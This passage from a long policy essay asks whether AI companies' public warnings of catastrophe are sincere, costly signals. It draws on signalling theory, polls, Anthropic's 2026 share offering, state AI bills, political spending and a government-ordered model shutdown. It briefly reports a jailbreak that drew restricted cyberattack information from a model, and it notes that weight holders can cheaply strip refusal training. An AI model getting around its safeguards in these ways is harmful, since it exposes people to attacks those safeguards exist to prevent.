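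Most real signals mix these mechanisms. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost. An AI company that sets up a safety team also pays both kinds of cost, first to recruit the researchers and then to keep employing them. Installments are weaker than sunk costs in one way, because the sender may stop paying them. Quek notes that they may therefore need tied hands to back them up.

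Reducible costs, a less familiar kind, are paid up front and at least partly offset if the signaler follows through. A government that threatens war can make the threat more believable by building bomb shelters, which are expensive but reduce its losses if it fights. Patell and Guest apply the idea to promises of restraint, proposing that a state put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its commitment. An AI company could deposit 12 with a third party that returns the money only if the company follows the rule that binds it alone. The sincere company would follow the rule at a net cost of 4 and get its deposit back. The insincere company would lose 12 either way, in profit if it followed the rule or in deposit if it broke it, which is more than the 10 it gains from being believed. This does not depend on voters or customers getting angry, but Patell and Guest admit that such arrangements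 have little precedent.

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down or fails to deliver. That definition fits tied hands better than sunk or installment costs, which the sender pays whether or not it follows through. The four-part classification also doesn't show which type of company would find an act worth its price. A testing facility has the same net cost for a company that fears its own models as for one that only wants to look careful, unless the fearful company also values the test results.

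In experiments with 1,707 American adults, Quek tested how people respond to each mechanism. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Average rating | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
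| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small costs made the threat more believable only when X could recover them by carrying it out. With the other three mechanisms, people found a threat with a small cost no more convincing than one with no cost, which suggests that companies will convince few people with token sacrifices.

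The comparison between mechanisms is less reliable. When the cost is 0, X pays nothing whatever it does, so all four groups were judging logically the same threat. Yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, and in three of the four experiments that gap was wider than the gap between a zero-cost threat and a very costly one. The wording seems to have mattered a great deal. The experiments also measured whether people believed the threat, not whether they would have been right to believe it.

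### Signals that are hard to fake

Outsiders rarely know what a company would gain from being believed, or what a warning costs it. They may find it easier to judge how hard the warning would be to fake, and Rosenstock recommends asking this about any signal from an AI developer. A gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air, which shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle would have trouble doing the same. Some poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colors, but harmless frogs have evolved the same colors and get the same protection. Fakeability is a matter of degree, and Rosenstock treats it as another way of looking at cost. A signal is hard to fake when its net cost is very high for the insincere type, even if the sincere type's cost is almost zero.

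A long, thoughtful essay about the dangers of AI used to be somewhat hard to fake, since somebody had to do the thinking. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that AI weakens this kind of evidence by making the products of mental effort easy to imitate. They cite an experiment in which people found apologies less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI tools. AI companies can produce serious-sounding documents more easily than almost anyone, so the apparent care in one is not much evidence that its authors are worried. Test results that outsiders can reproduce are much harder to fake.

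Old statements are harder to fake than new ones. Spence uses "signal" for things the sender can still change and "index" for things the sender cannot, including a past record. Sam Altman's February 2015 writing about superhuman machine intelligence is now an index. He cannot have written it to help OpenAI sell anything in 2026, but it is evidence only of what he believed in 2015.

A signal can also become easier to fake once people reward it. Rosenstock gives the example of a British colonial government that offered a bounty for dead cobras to reduce their number, but the bounty encouraged people to breed cobras. If regulators start to trust companies that publish safety policies, companies that don't care about safety will publish them too.

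### Four questions to ask about a warning

Evan Hubinger's post about extinction risk is a useful test case for these ideas. We can ask four questions about it, or about any other warning.

1. **What is its net cost?** Observers who disagreed about whether the post helped or hurt Anthropic were disagreeing about whether its net cost was even positive. An estimate has to include the attention and investment that a warning attracts as well as the business it drives away.

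2. **Does the cost differ by type?** If the post frightened investors, it would have frightened them just as much had Hubinger not believed it, so lost investment cannot show that he did. A difference has to come from something else, such as the trouble of hiding his real opinion from colleagues, or the value that a sincere company puts on the precautions a warning might bring about.

3. **Can outsiders see it?** Anyone could read the post, but few people outside Anthropic could know whether it caused Hubinger any difficulty at work, and a cost that nobody can see persuades nobody. Sacrifices that consist of not doing something are especially hard to see. Patell and Guest point out that to prove it has no dangerous AI systems, a country would have to show that it has no secret ones, and a company that says it is holding back a model may have a similar problem.

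4. **Can the company reverse it?** Hubinger can change his mind, but he cannot make people forget what he wrote. Anthropic can abandon a policy or close a research team much more easily. Some technical safeguards are also easy to reverse. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

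## What a warning costs and earns with customers and investors

Many skeptics think that a catastrophe warning earns more than it costs. Sam Altman may have given the shortest version of their argument in 2015, when he told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (quoted in Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*).

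### The publicity argument

A fuller version comes from Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio, a professor of communication, asks what investors in the most valuable companies in history could be paying for, if not the most powerful technology in history. He then asks what could be more powerful than a technology that can cause extinction. If AI can wipe out civilization, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". The argument has three premises:

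1. A warning that AI could kill everyone makes people think that AI is very powerful.
2. People who think AI is very powerful are more likely to invest in it or buy it.
3. These gains are larger than whatever the warning costs in fear and distrust.

Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI generate press coverage and impress potential investors. After the 2023 extinction statement, law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing", reasoning that a business that believes AI is powerful enough to end the world will not want its competitors to be the only ones using it. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an article on a marketing site, argues that a company warning about its own product sounds more honest than one praising it. It calls the resulting boost to a company's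 valuation the "apocalypse premium".

The argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. Serazio thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it, and Calo thought most people who signed the 2023 statement were genuinely concerned. Marx is more suspicious of the motive. But even if all three premises are true, they show only that a warning earns a company more than it costs, so a sincere company and an insincere one would both give it.

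This kind of publicity also works only on people who believe at least part of the warning. Someone who reads Serazio and concludes that extinction talk is a sales pitch has less reason to be impressed by it.

### When danger suggests power

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls these warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport wants to show how absurd the AI companies' behavior is, but his example also shows why danger usually doesn't sell. A risk of fire doesn't suggest that a truck is powerful, because danger suggests power only when the power causes the danger.

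Some of AI companies' warnings suggest that their products are capable. A company that says its model could help someone design a pathogen, for example, is implying that the model is good at biology. Other warnings are closer to admitting a defect, as when a company says it does not know how to make its models do what it intends. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is mostly of this second kind, although a customer might reasonably reply that Anthropic is not selling superintelligence today.

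The best experimental evidence on how people respond to extinction warnings comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI causing a catastrophe, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing many hypotheses.

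Extinction headlines seem to make people think AI is somewhat more capable of causing extinction. The publicity argument holds only if they also conclude, separately, that AI is more capable of doing their work. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI regulation and feelings toward AI, but did not measure willingness to use or buy it. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. This effect was weaker in the third experiment, but it is what we would expect if readers take the headlines to mean that AI is unsafe as well as powerful.

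People can change their minds much more when they hear the case at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and a two-sided discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. However, the attendees had chosen to come, the study had no comparison group, and nobody asked attendees whether they bought a subscription afterward.

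### Did the warnings bring in the money?

Serazio notes that the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. This order fits his argument, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the letter and the investment. It worked surprisingly well, which led some people to invest in AI and others to worry about it.

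Fear of extinction also gives people little reason to buy an AI product, since a subscription to Claude would not protect them. People who fear that AI might take their jobs do have a reason to learn to use it before their colleagues do. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) describes a 20-year-old student who felt she had to learn AI to stay competitive, even if using it conflicted with her ethics. The publicity argument should therefore work better for warnings about jobs than for warnings about extinction.

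But several AI executives softened their warnings about jobs in 2026. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) noted in June that the change came just before expected share offerings by OpenAI and Anthropic and during a surge of consumer hostility. In April, Fortune (2026) had reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, was asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric. Fortune wrote that statements about AI's effect on jobs may have helped justify some companies' valuations but had also contributed to the backlash. If the companies had thought that frightening people was profitable, they would presumably have kept doing it.

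The State of AI predicted in June 2026 that warnings of extinction would disappear in the same way. Companies would quietly drop them before selling shares, because investors were asking founders to stop terrifying customers. Instead, Hubinger and Dario Amodei gave some of their starkest warnings in September, about two months before Anthropic's offering. Either Anthropic thought these warnings would not hurt the offering much, or its leaders and staff thought the warnings were worth the damage.

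### Companies that do not use fear

Garrison Lovely objected that other large technology companies would use fear too if it paid. In 2024 he collected statements by leaders of those companies, and only Elon Musk had said outright that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped".

The division looked similar in September 2026. Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with leading figures at Musk's xAI, wanted some form of outside governance, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the worries. Supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were also much less keen on outside governance. Like Nvidia, they have commercial reasons to disagree, since a business that gives its models away does not benefit from the idea that only a few careful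 companies should have them.

Other industries have also handled the dangers of their products differently from AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, points out that cigarette companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, and that the nuclear industry always minimized the risk of a catastrophe. Kayser-Bril concludes that AI companies have found a radically new strategy, which benefits them mainly by drawing politicians' attention away from harms that AI already causes. But reactor makers could also have advertised the power of their product by dwelling on its dangers, and they evidently didn't think it would help. AI companies may have found a sales technique that other industries missed, or some of their leaders may believe their own warnings.

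Meta is a better comparison than Nvidia or a cigarette company, because it trains its own large models and competes with OpenAI for people who want an AI agent. Zuckerberg (2026) wrote on X in September that people will not want agents that are "misaligned with them", so companies already have a strong incentive to fix the problem. He expected trust and alignment to be among the main differences between agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Zuckerberg thought competition would make models safe without a coordinated slowdown.

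Zuckerberg, in other words, was trying to use safety as a selling point without first warning people of danger. If warnings of catastrophe reliably attracted customers, Meta would have much the same reason to issue them as OpenAI does. Meta may have judged that they don't, or that people wouldn't find them convincing from a company best known for social media. Either way, its behavior is evidence against the claim that any AI company can profit from fear. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has built its reputation on being careful.

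### What frightened customers do

Americans were worried about AI before the warnings of September 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples, all of which found more negative views than positive ones. The table shows three of them and an earlier Pew survey from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

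| Survey in 2026 | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society | 16% expect a positive effect |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good than harm |
| Pew, June | 52% are more concerned than excited | 9% are more excited than concerned |
| Ipsos, October | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society | 2% call it "extremely good" |

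In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also quotes Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, as saying that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

Company warnings probably explain only some of the rise in concern about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about that outcome in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Both groups had heard the same executives, so party politics must have at least affected how people responded, and may have been the main cause.

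September's warnings had no obvious effect on how people felt about the pace of AI, either. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that an AP-NORC poll had found 64%. The two polls may not be exactly comparable, but a large change would probably have shown up.

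People who dislike AI also keep using it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew had changed the wording of the question. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, and younger adults were also much more likely than older ones to use ChatGPT. These findings count against the idea that frightened customers leave, but they don't show that fear attracts customers, since use might have grown even faster if everyone had been less afraid.

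The same survey found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 14% used Meta AI and only 6% used Claude. Anthropic therefore had fewer consumers whom its warnings might frighten than its main rivals did, which may be one reason its leaders were willing to talk this way.

AI companies' paid advertising suggests that their marketing departments do not consider extinction a strong selling point. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, which are familiar ways to sell software. In his examples, AI organizes a book club and writes a child's fan letter.

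Public hostility can cost the companies money even if nobody cancels a subscription. Axios, citing CNBC, reported that opponents blocked or delayed 48 data center projects in 2025, together worth more than $150 billion. People oppose data centers for many reasons, so extinction warnings can't be blamed for all of this. Any losses the warnings do cause fall on the whole industry, while a reputation for being careful belongs to one company, so Anthropic might gain from a warning that makes AI companies as a group worse off. Altman seems to have had something like this in mind in April 2026, when he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

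### Business customers and recruits

There is much less evidence about business customers. The State of AI argues that danger is a poor selling point with procurement officers, who do not want to lose their jobs for choosing a reckless supplier, but it offers no data. A nervous procurement officer could just as easily choose the supplier that talks most about safety.

The closest experiments tested ordinary shoppers. According to Customer Experience Dive, Mesut Cicek and a colleague showed about 300 people nearly identical descriptions of a television. People were less likely to want it when the description said "AI-powered" than when it said "new technology". The effect was larger for a car, and Cicek said it was stronger for products people see as risky. The participants read a label, not a warning, but the result makes it harder to assume that people who associate AI with danger will want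 more of it.

A warning might also make existing customers get less out of the product. In *The guarded engagement loop*, Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref (2026) suggest that people who are conscious of AI's risks tell it less about their task and give up after a poor first answer. They then get worse results, which confirm their distrust. Nobody has yet tested this theory as a whole, and it mostly discusses worries about privacy, safety and professional ethics, not extinction.

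Warnings probably help companies recruit some researchers, since those who fear AI may prefer an employer who shares the fear. Lovely argued in 2024 that companies no longer needed doomsday fears to attract engineers, if they ever had. But safety researchers choose employers for different reasons than engineers who want to work on the best models. Hiring worried people is also risky, because they can resign in public, as Coxon did, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

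### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, about ten weeks after Coxon's resignation. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), it sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offering price. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion in a private sale. Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune that the shares fell below $83 within a week, but by December 4, Fortune put them about 45% above that price, at roughly $120.

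It can make sense for investors to pay so much for part of a company whose own staff say its technology could kill them, because no other investment would pay out after human extinction either. Suppose an investor expects a share in Anthropic and a share in a supermarket chain each to be worth $100 in a year. If she comes to believe that there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone first, the expected value of both falls to $90, so she has no reason to prefer the supermarket. If the warning also convinces her that Anthropic's technology is powerful enough to make its share worth $120 if humanity survives, that share's expected value is $108. She could therefore believe the warning and buy more Anthropic shares because of it.

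A catastrophe that didn't kill everyone would hurt Anthropic's shareholders more than those of an unrelated business, such as a supermarket. The supermarket would survive, but Anthropic might face lawsuits, a ban or a mass departure of customers. Amodei's vaguer talk of things going "really, really badly" could therefore worry a careful investor more than Hubinger's prediction about everyone dying.

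The offering shows that the warnings did not stop Anthropic from raising a record sum. It can't show whether Anthropic would have raised more or less without them, for several reasons:

- Investors and the banks selling the shares knew about the September warnings when they settled on $83. The company's prospectus had also listed catastrophe among the risks. The first-day rise mostly reflects how cautiously the sellers set the price, and new shares often rise on their first day anyway.
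- A great deal else was going on. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, mentions the company's large losses, investors' unease about borrowing for data centers, turmoil at Nvidia and a new Congress that would include opponents of data centers.
- The price went from below $83 to about $120 in roughly two weeks, while the September warnings stayed the same. Other influences on the price were evidently large enough to hide any moderate effect of the warnings.

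Now that Anthropic's shares trade daily, researchers could do better with an event study, which measures how a price moves just after news breaks. They would need to choose, by a rule fixed in advance, several dozen warnings that investors did not expect and that did not coincide with the release of a new model. For each warning, they could compare Anthropic's shares over the next few hours with those of other AI companies, to see whether a warning helps the company that gives it, and with the whole market, to see whether it hurts the industry. Even then, the price might fall because investors expected new laws rather than lost customers.

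A randomized experiment would be more useful for studying customers. Researchers could show business buyers the same AI product with no warning, with a warning that stresses its power, or with a warning that its maker cannot fully control it, and see who signs a contract. They should also vary whether the warning comes from the maker or a competitor. I expect both the content and the source of the warning to matter a great deal. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

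### The net cost for each audience

The evidence supports only tentative judgments about which audiences make a warning expensive.

| Audience | Probable net cost | Does it differ between a sincere and an insincere company? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Positive but small, and partly borne by competitors | Hardly |
| Business customers | Unknown, and possibly negative for a company with a reputation for safety | Hardly |
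| Investors | Around zero or negative for warnings of extinction, and perhaps positive for smaller catastrophes | Hardly |
| Recruits | Negative at first, with a risk of public resignations later | Somewhat |

With the first three audiences, a warning costs a sincere speaker about as much as an insincere one, because customers and investors can't see what the speaker believes. People who call the warnings publicity are too confident about how much money warnings make, but their critics can't show that the warnings are sincere by pointing to lost sales.

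Unlike customers and investors, recruits eventually see the company from the inside, so an insincere company that attracts worried researchers has more people to hide its real opinion from. But Coxon's resignation does not show that Anthropic's leaders were insincere. He could have believed they were sincere and left because he thought they were making a terrible mistake.

A company that only wanted publicity would do best to stress how powerful its models are and how well it controls them. Hubinger's admission about superintelligence is a worse advertisement, so an insincere company would be less likely than a sincere one to want him to make it. That part of his post is therefore probably some evidence of sincerity, with a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1. The ratio is not higher because, as The State of AI observes, admitting one's own failings is also quite a good way to sound trustworthy.

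## What a warning costs and earns with governments

Governments, unlike customers and investors, can make a company act on its own warning. If Anthropic tells lawmakers that AI could kill everyone, they may pass a law that slows Anthropic down. A company that believed the warning might welcome that law, while one that didn't would see only the expense. Warning a government therefore looks like a better signal of sincerity than warning a customer.

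Skeptics reply that the companies want the laws. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the companies they should restrain. Fortune (2024) described the same worry, that a handful of developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, could gain at the expense of wider competition. Other critics, such as Kayser-Bril, think the companies mainly want to distract politicians from the harms AI already causes.

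### What each hypothesis predicts

Regulatory capture usually works through fixed costs. Suppose a safety audit costs $5 million a year, whatever the developer's size. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 10% for one that takes in $50 million, so the larger company might benefit overall despite paying for the audit. Open-weight developers have a different problem. If a regulator objects to their model, nobody can recall the copies that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it.

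| If warnings mainly... | The company should back | The company should oppose |
|---|---|---|
| invite rules it does not want | Regulation in general terms | Detailed bills that bind it, unless it thinks the danger justifies them |
| help it capture regulation | Licenses, fixed costs, low thresholds and limits on open-weight models | Exemptions for small developers, and rules that burden it more than its rivals |
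| distract politicians | Rules about remote catastrophes that change little today | Rules about privacy, discrimination, chatbots and jobs |

A company would call for regulation in general terms under any of these hypotheses, so such calls are almost worthless as evidence. Its position on the text of a bill and the money that it and its leaders spend are more useful.

### California and New York

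The first serious test was California's SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and tied their liability for a disaster to the quality of those plans. Because of that threshold, it would have been a poor way to keep startups from competing.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in an August 21 letter to its sponsor, but said it supported federal regulation. Meta, Microsoft and Google also opposed the bill and sent lawmakers long letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Anthropic thought the bill gave regulators too much authority but concluded that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill, but Governor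 Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 does not fit well with the capture hypothesis. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a commentary from the time, asked whether people who had said the bill would hand OpenAI a permanent monopoly would now take that back, and challenged OpenAI to say whether it would support an identical federal law. A company can sincerely prefer federal rules to state ones, but stating that preference doesn't expose it to regulation while Congress is passing no such rules.

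Some employees disagreed with their employers about SB 1047. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that staff at several frontier companies signed a statement supporting the bill, in which they said the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. Their signatures are some evidence that the alarm inside these companies was real, but not that the people who set company policy shared it.

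The next two laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require less. They mainly make large developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains that most of SB 53 applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For those companies, the $5 million audit in the example above would cost less than 1% of revenue. The version of the RAISE Act then awaiting the governor's signature instead covered anyone who had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, which would have included companies with no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence.

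A company seeking regulatory capture should have preferred New York's threshold to California's. Anthropic backed both laws, but this is weak evidence either way because disclosure requires little extra work from a company that already publishes its safety tests.

The RAISE Act might have required more. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, consulted companies including OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting it. According to the news report *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, he says those negotiations removed a requirement for outside audits, which the industry refused to accept. Governor Kathy Hochul then scaled the bill back further before signing it.

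### Outside audits

By 2026 both companies had accepted audits in some form. Illinois passed SB 315, which requires developers to hire an outside auditor once a year. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it, though OpenAI's support surprised some of its critics. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reported that, with Congress deadlocked, OpenAI's Chris Lehane hopes to set national policy one state at a time, a plan he calls "reverse federalism." That plan weakens OpenAI's earlier objection to SB 1047, that the federal government should make such rules.

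Massachusetts went further in July, when its Senate passed a bill requiring outside evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of frontier models at least every 120 days and publish their findings. Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", while OpenAI asked for something like the Illinois law instead (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Google also opposes the bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

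The third-party audits in the two states' rules examine different things. The Illinois auditor mainly checks that a company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. The Massachusetts evaluators would assess whether a model could help cause a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, regardless of what the company's guidelines say. Donnie Fowler of OpenAI compared the Illinois audit to checking a car's brake lights and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking its engine apart every few months. A company that has warned that its technology might kill everyone might want the more thorough evaluation.

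| Bill | Main requirement | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Safety plans, with liability tied to them | Benefits outweigh drawbacks | Opposed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Disclosure | Backed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal and international frameworks |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Disclosure | Backed | Consulted on the text |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Yearly audit of compliance | Backed | Backed |
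| Massachusetts, pending | Evaluation of danger every 120 days | Backs | Opposes |

Bores complains that OpenAI's lobbying contradicts its warnings, citing Massachusetts as one example. He is about half right. OpenAI did try to replace the stronger rule with a weaker one, and its executives were writing to lawmakers in August, only weeks before Pachocki's essay. But it did not oppose every mandatory audit, and it argued that the reviews would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks, a reason a sincere company could also give. OpenAI replied in Axios that it is working on safeguards governments do not yet require, such as a policy for reporting serious incidents, but this does not answer the complaint about audits.

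The Massachusetts case is evidence against the usual capture hypothesis, that large developers support regulation to protect themselves from small ones. OpenAI and Google can pay evaluators as easily as Anthropic can, so such a rule should have attracted all three. The case does not rule out a narrower version, in which the law favors Anthropic over other large developers. Anthropic says that it, two governments and several private organizations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its latest model before release. If Anthropic already does most of what the law requires, complying would cost it less than it would cost OpenAI, and Anthropic could gain from the law even if it did not believe its own warnings.

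The distraction hypothesis also has little support. PYMNTS reports that Rhode Island enacted chatbot safeguards in June 2026 and that California lawmakers were working on audits, chatbots and privacy at the same time. Extinction headlines did not distract the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, though those participants were not legislators. The companies may still have hoped to distract people, but if so, it hasn't worked very well.

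### Political money

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

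Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the Public First committees, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Meta, whose leaders rarely warn of catastrophe, has its own political committees. The online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that they spent $1.9 million and that two of them, which were dormant, held another $65 million.

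Bores's run for Congress became the most expensive fight. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary in New York, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. But this kind of spending can influence policy without winning elections. Bores said he first saw the campaign against him as "a message to the governor", who was then deciding what to do with Bores's bill (Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*).

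These donations are hard to interpret. Brockman gave his own money, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Still, a company's president does not usually spend heavily against policies that the company badly wants. On the other side, Sledge notes that Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its gift on elections, so we cannot simply credit Anthropic with the $15 million for Bores.

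The sums are also small for the companies involved. Anthropic's $20 million was about 0.002% of the $965 billion at which investors valued it that spring. An insincere company could easily spend that much to look sincere, so which side the money went to is more informative than the amount. Anthropic and Amodei funded the side that wants tighter rules, while OpenAI's president backed the side that wants looser ones.

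### Amodei's proposal to let government block models

Anthropic asked for its most demanding rule in June 2026. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that disclosure laws were no longer enough and that the United States should regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He made these proposals, among others:

- Outside experts would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
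- The government could block a model, or reverse its release, if the tests showed unacceptable risk.
- The law would limit this power to those four dangers and protect companies from political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

He explained Anthropic's earlier caution by saying that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have required a lot of useless paperwork. This is also why he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. The explanation is reasonable, but a company that supported only weak rules while strong ones had a chance of passing could give the same one.

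The proposal fits the capture hypothesis in one respect, since a power to reverse releases threatens open-weight developers much more than it threatens Anthropic. But Anthropic had released one of the most capable models the day before the essay appeared, so its own products would have been among the first that a regulator examined. Contrary to the distraction hypothesis, the essay does not steer politicians away from nearer problems. It spends a whole section on job losses and suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" could help pay for a basic income. However, the four tests leave out discrimination, privacy and most other harms to consumers.

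Amodei described the legislative proposals accompanying the essay as "first steps to signal our seriousness". A proposal that no legislator has introduced is close to cheap talk, but these became a costlier signal two days later.

### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company considered it unsafe for general release. Anthropic gave it to 12 American technology and finance companies, and later to many more organizations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with similar abilities and safeguards intended to prevent cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, a version without some of those safeguards, to a small number of trusted organizations.

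Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable to give restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, he did so the same day.

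On June 12 the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Accounts of that day conflict. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security concern. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem, and officials told Politico they had spent hours asking for cooperation.

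Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and said that publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. It repeated that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

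The directive did not come from such a process, and a Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed it or needed to (S&P Global (2026)). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, yet it covered foreigners from every country and did not identify the military use.

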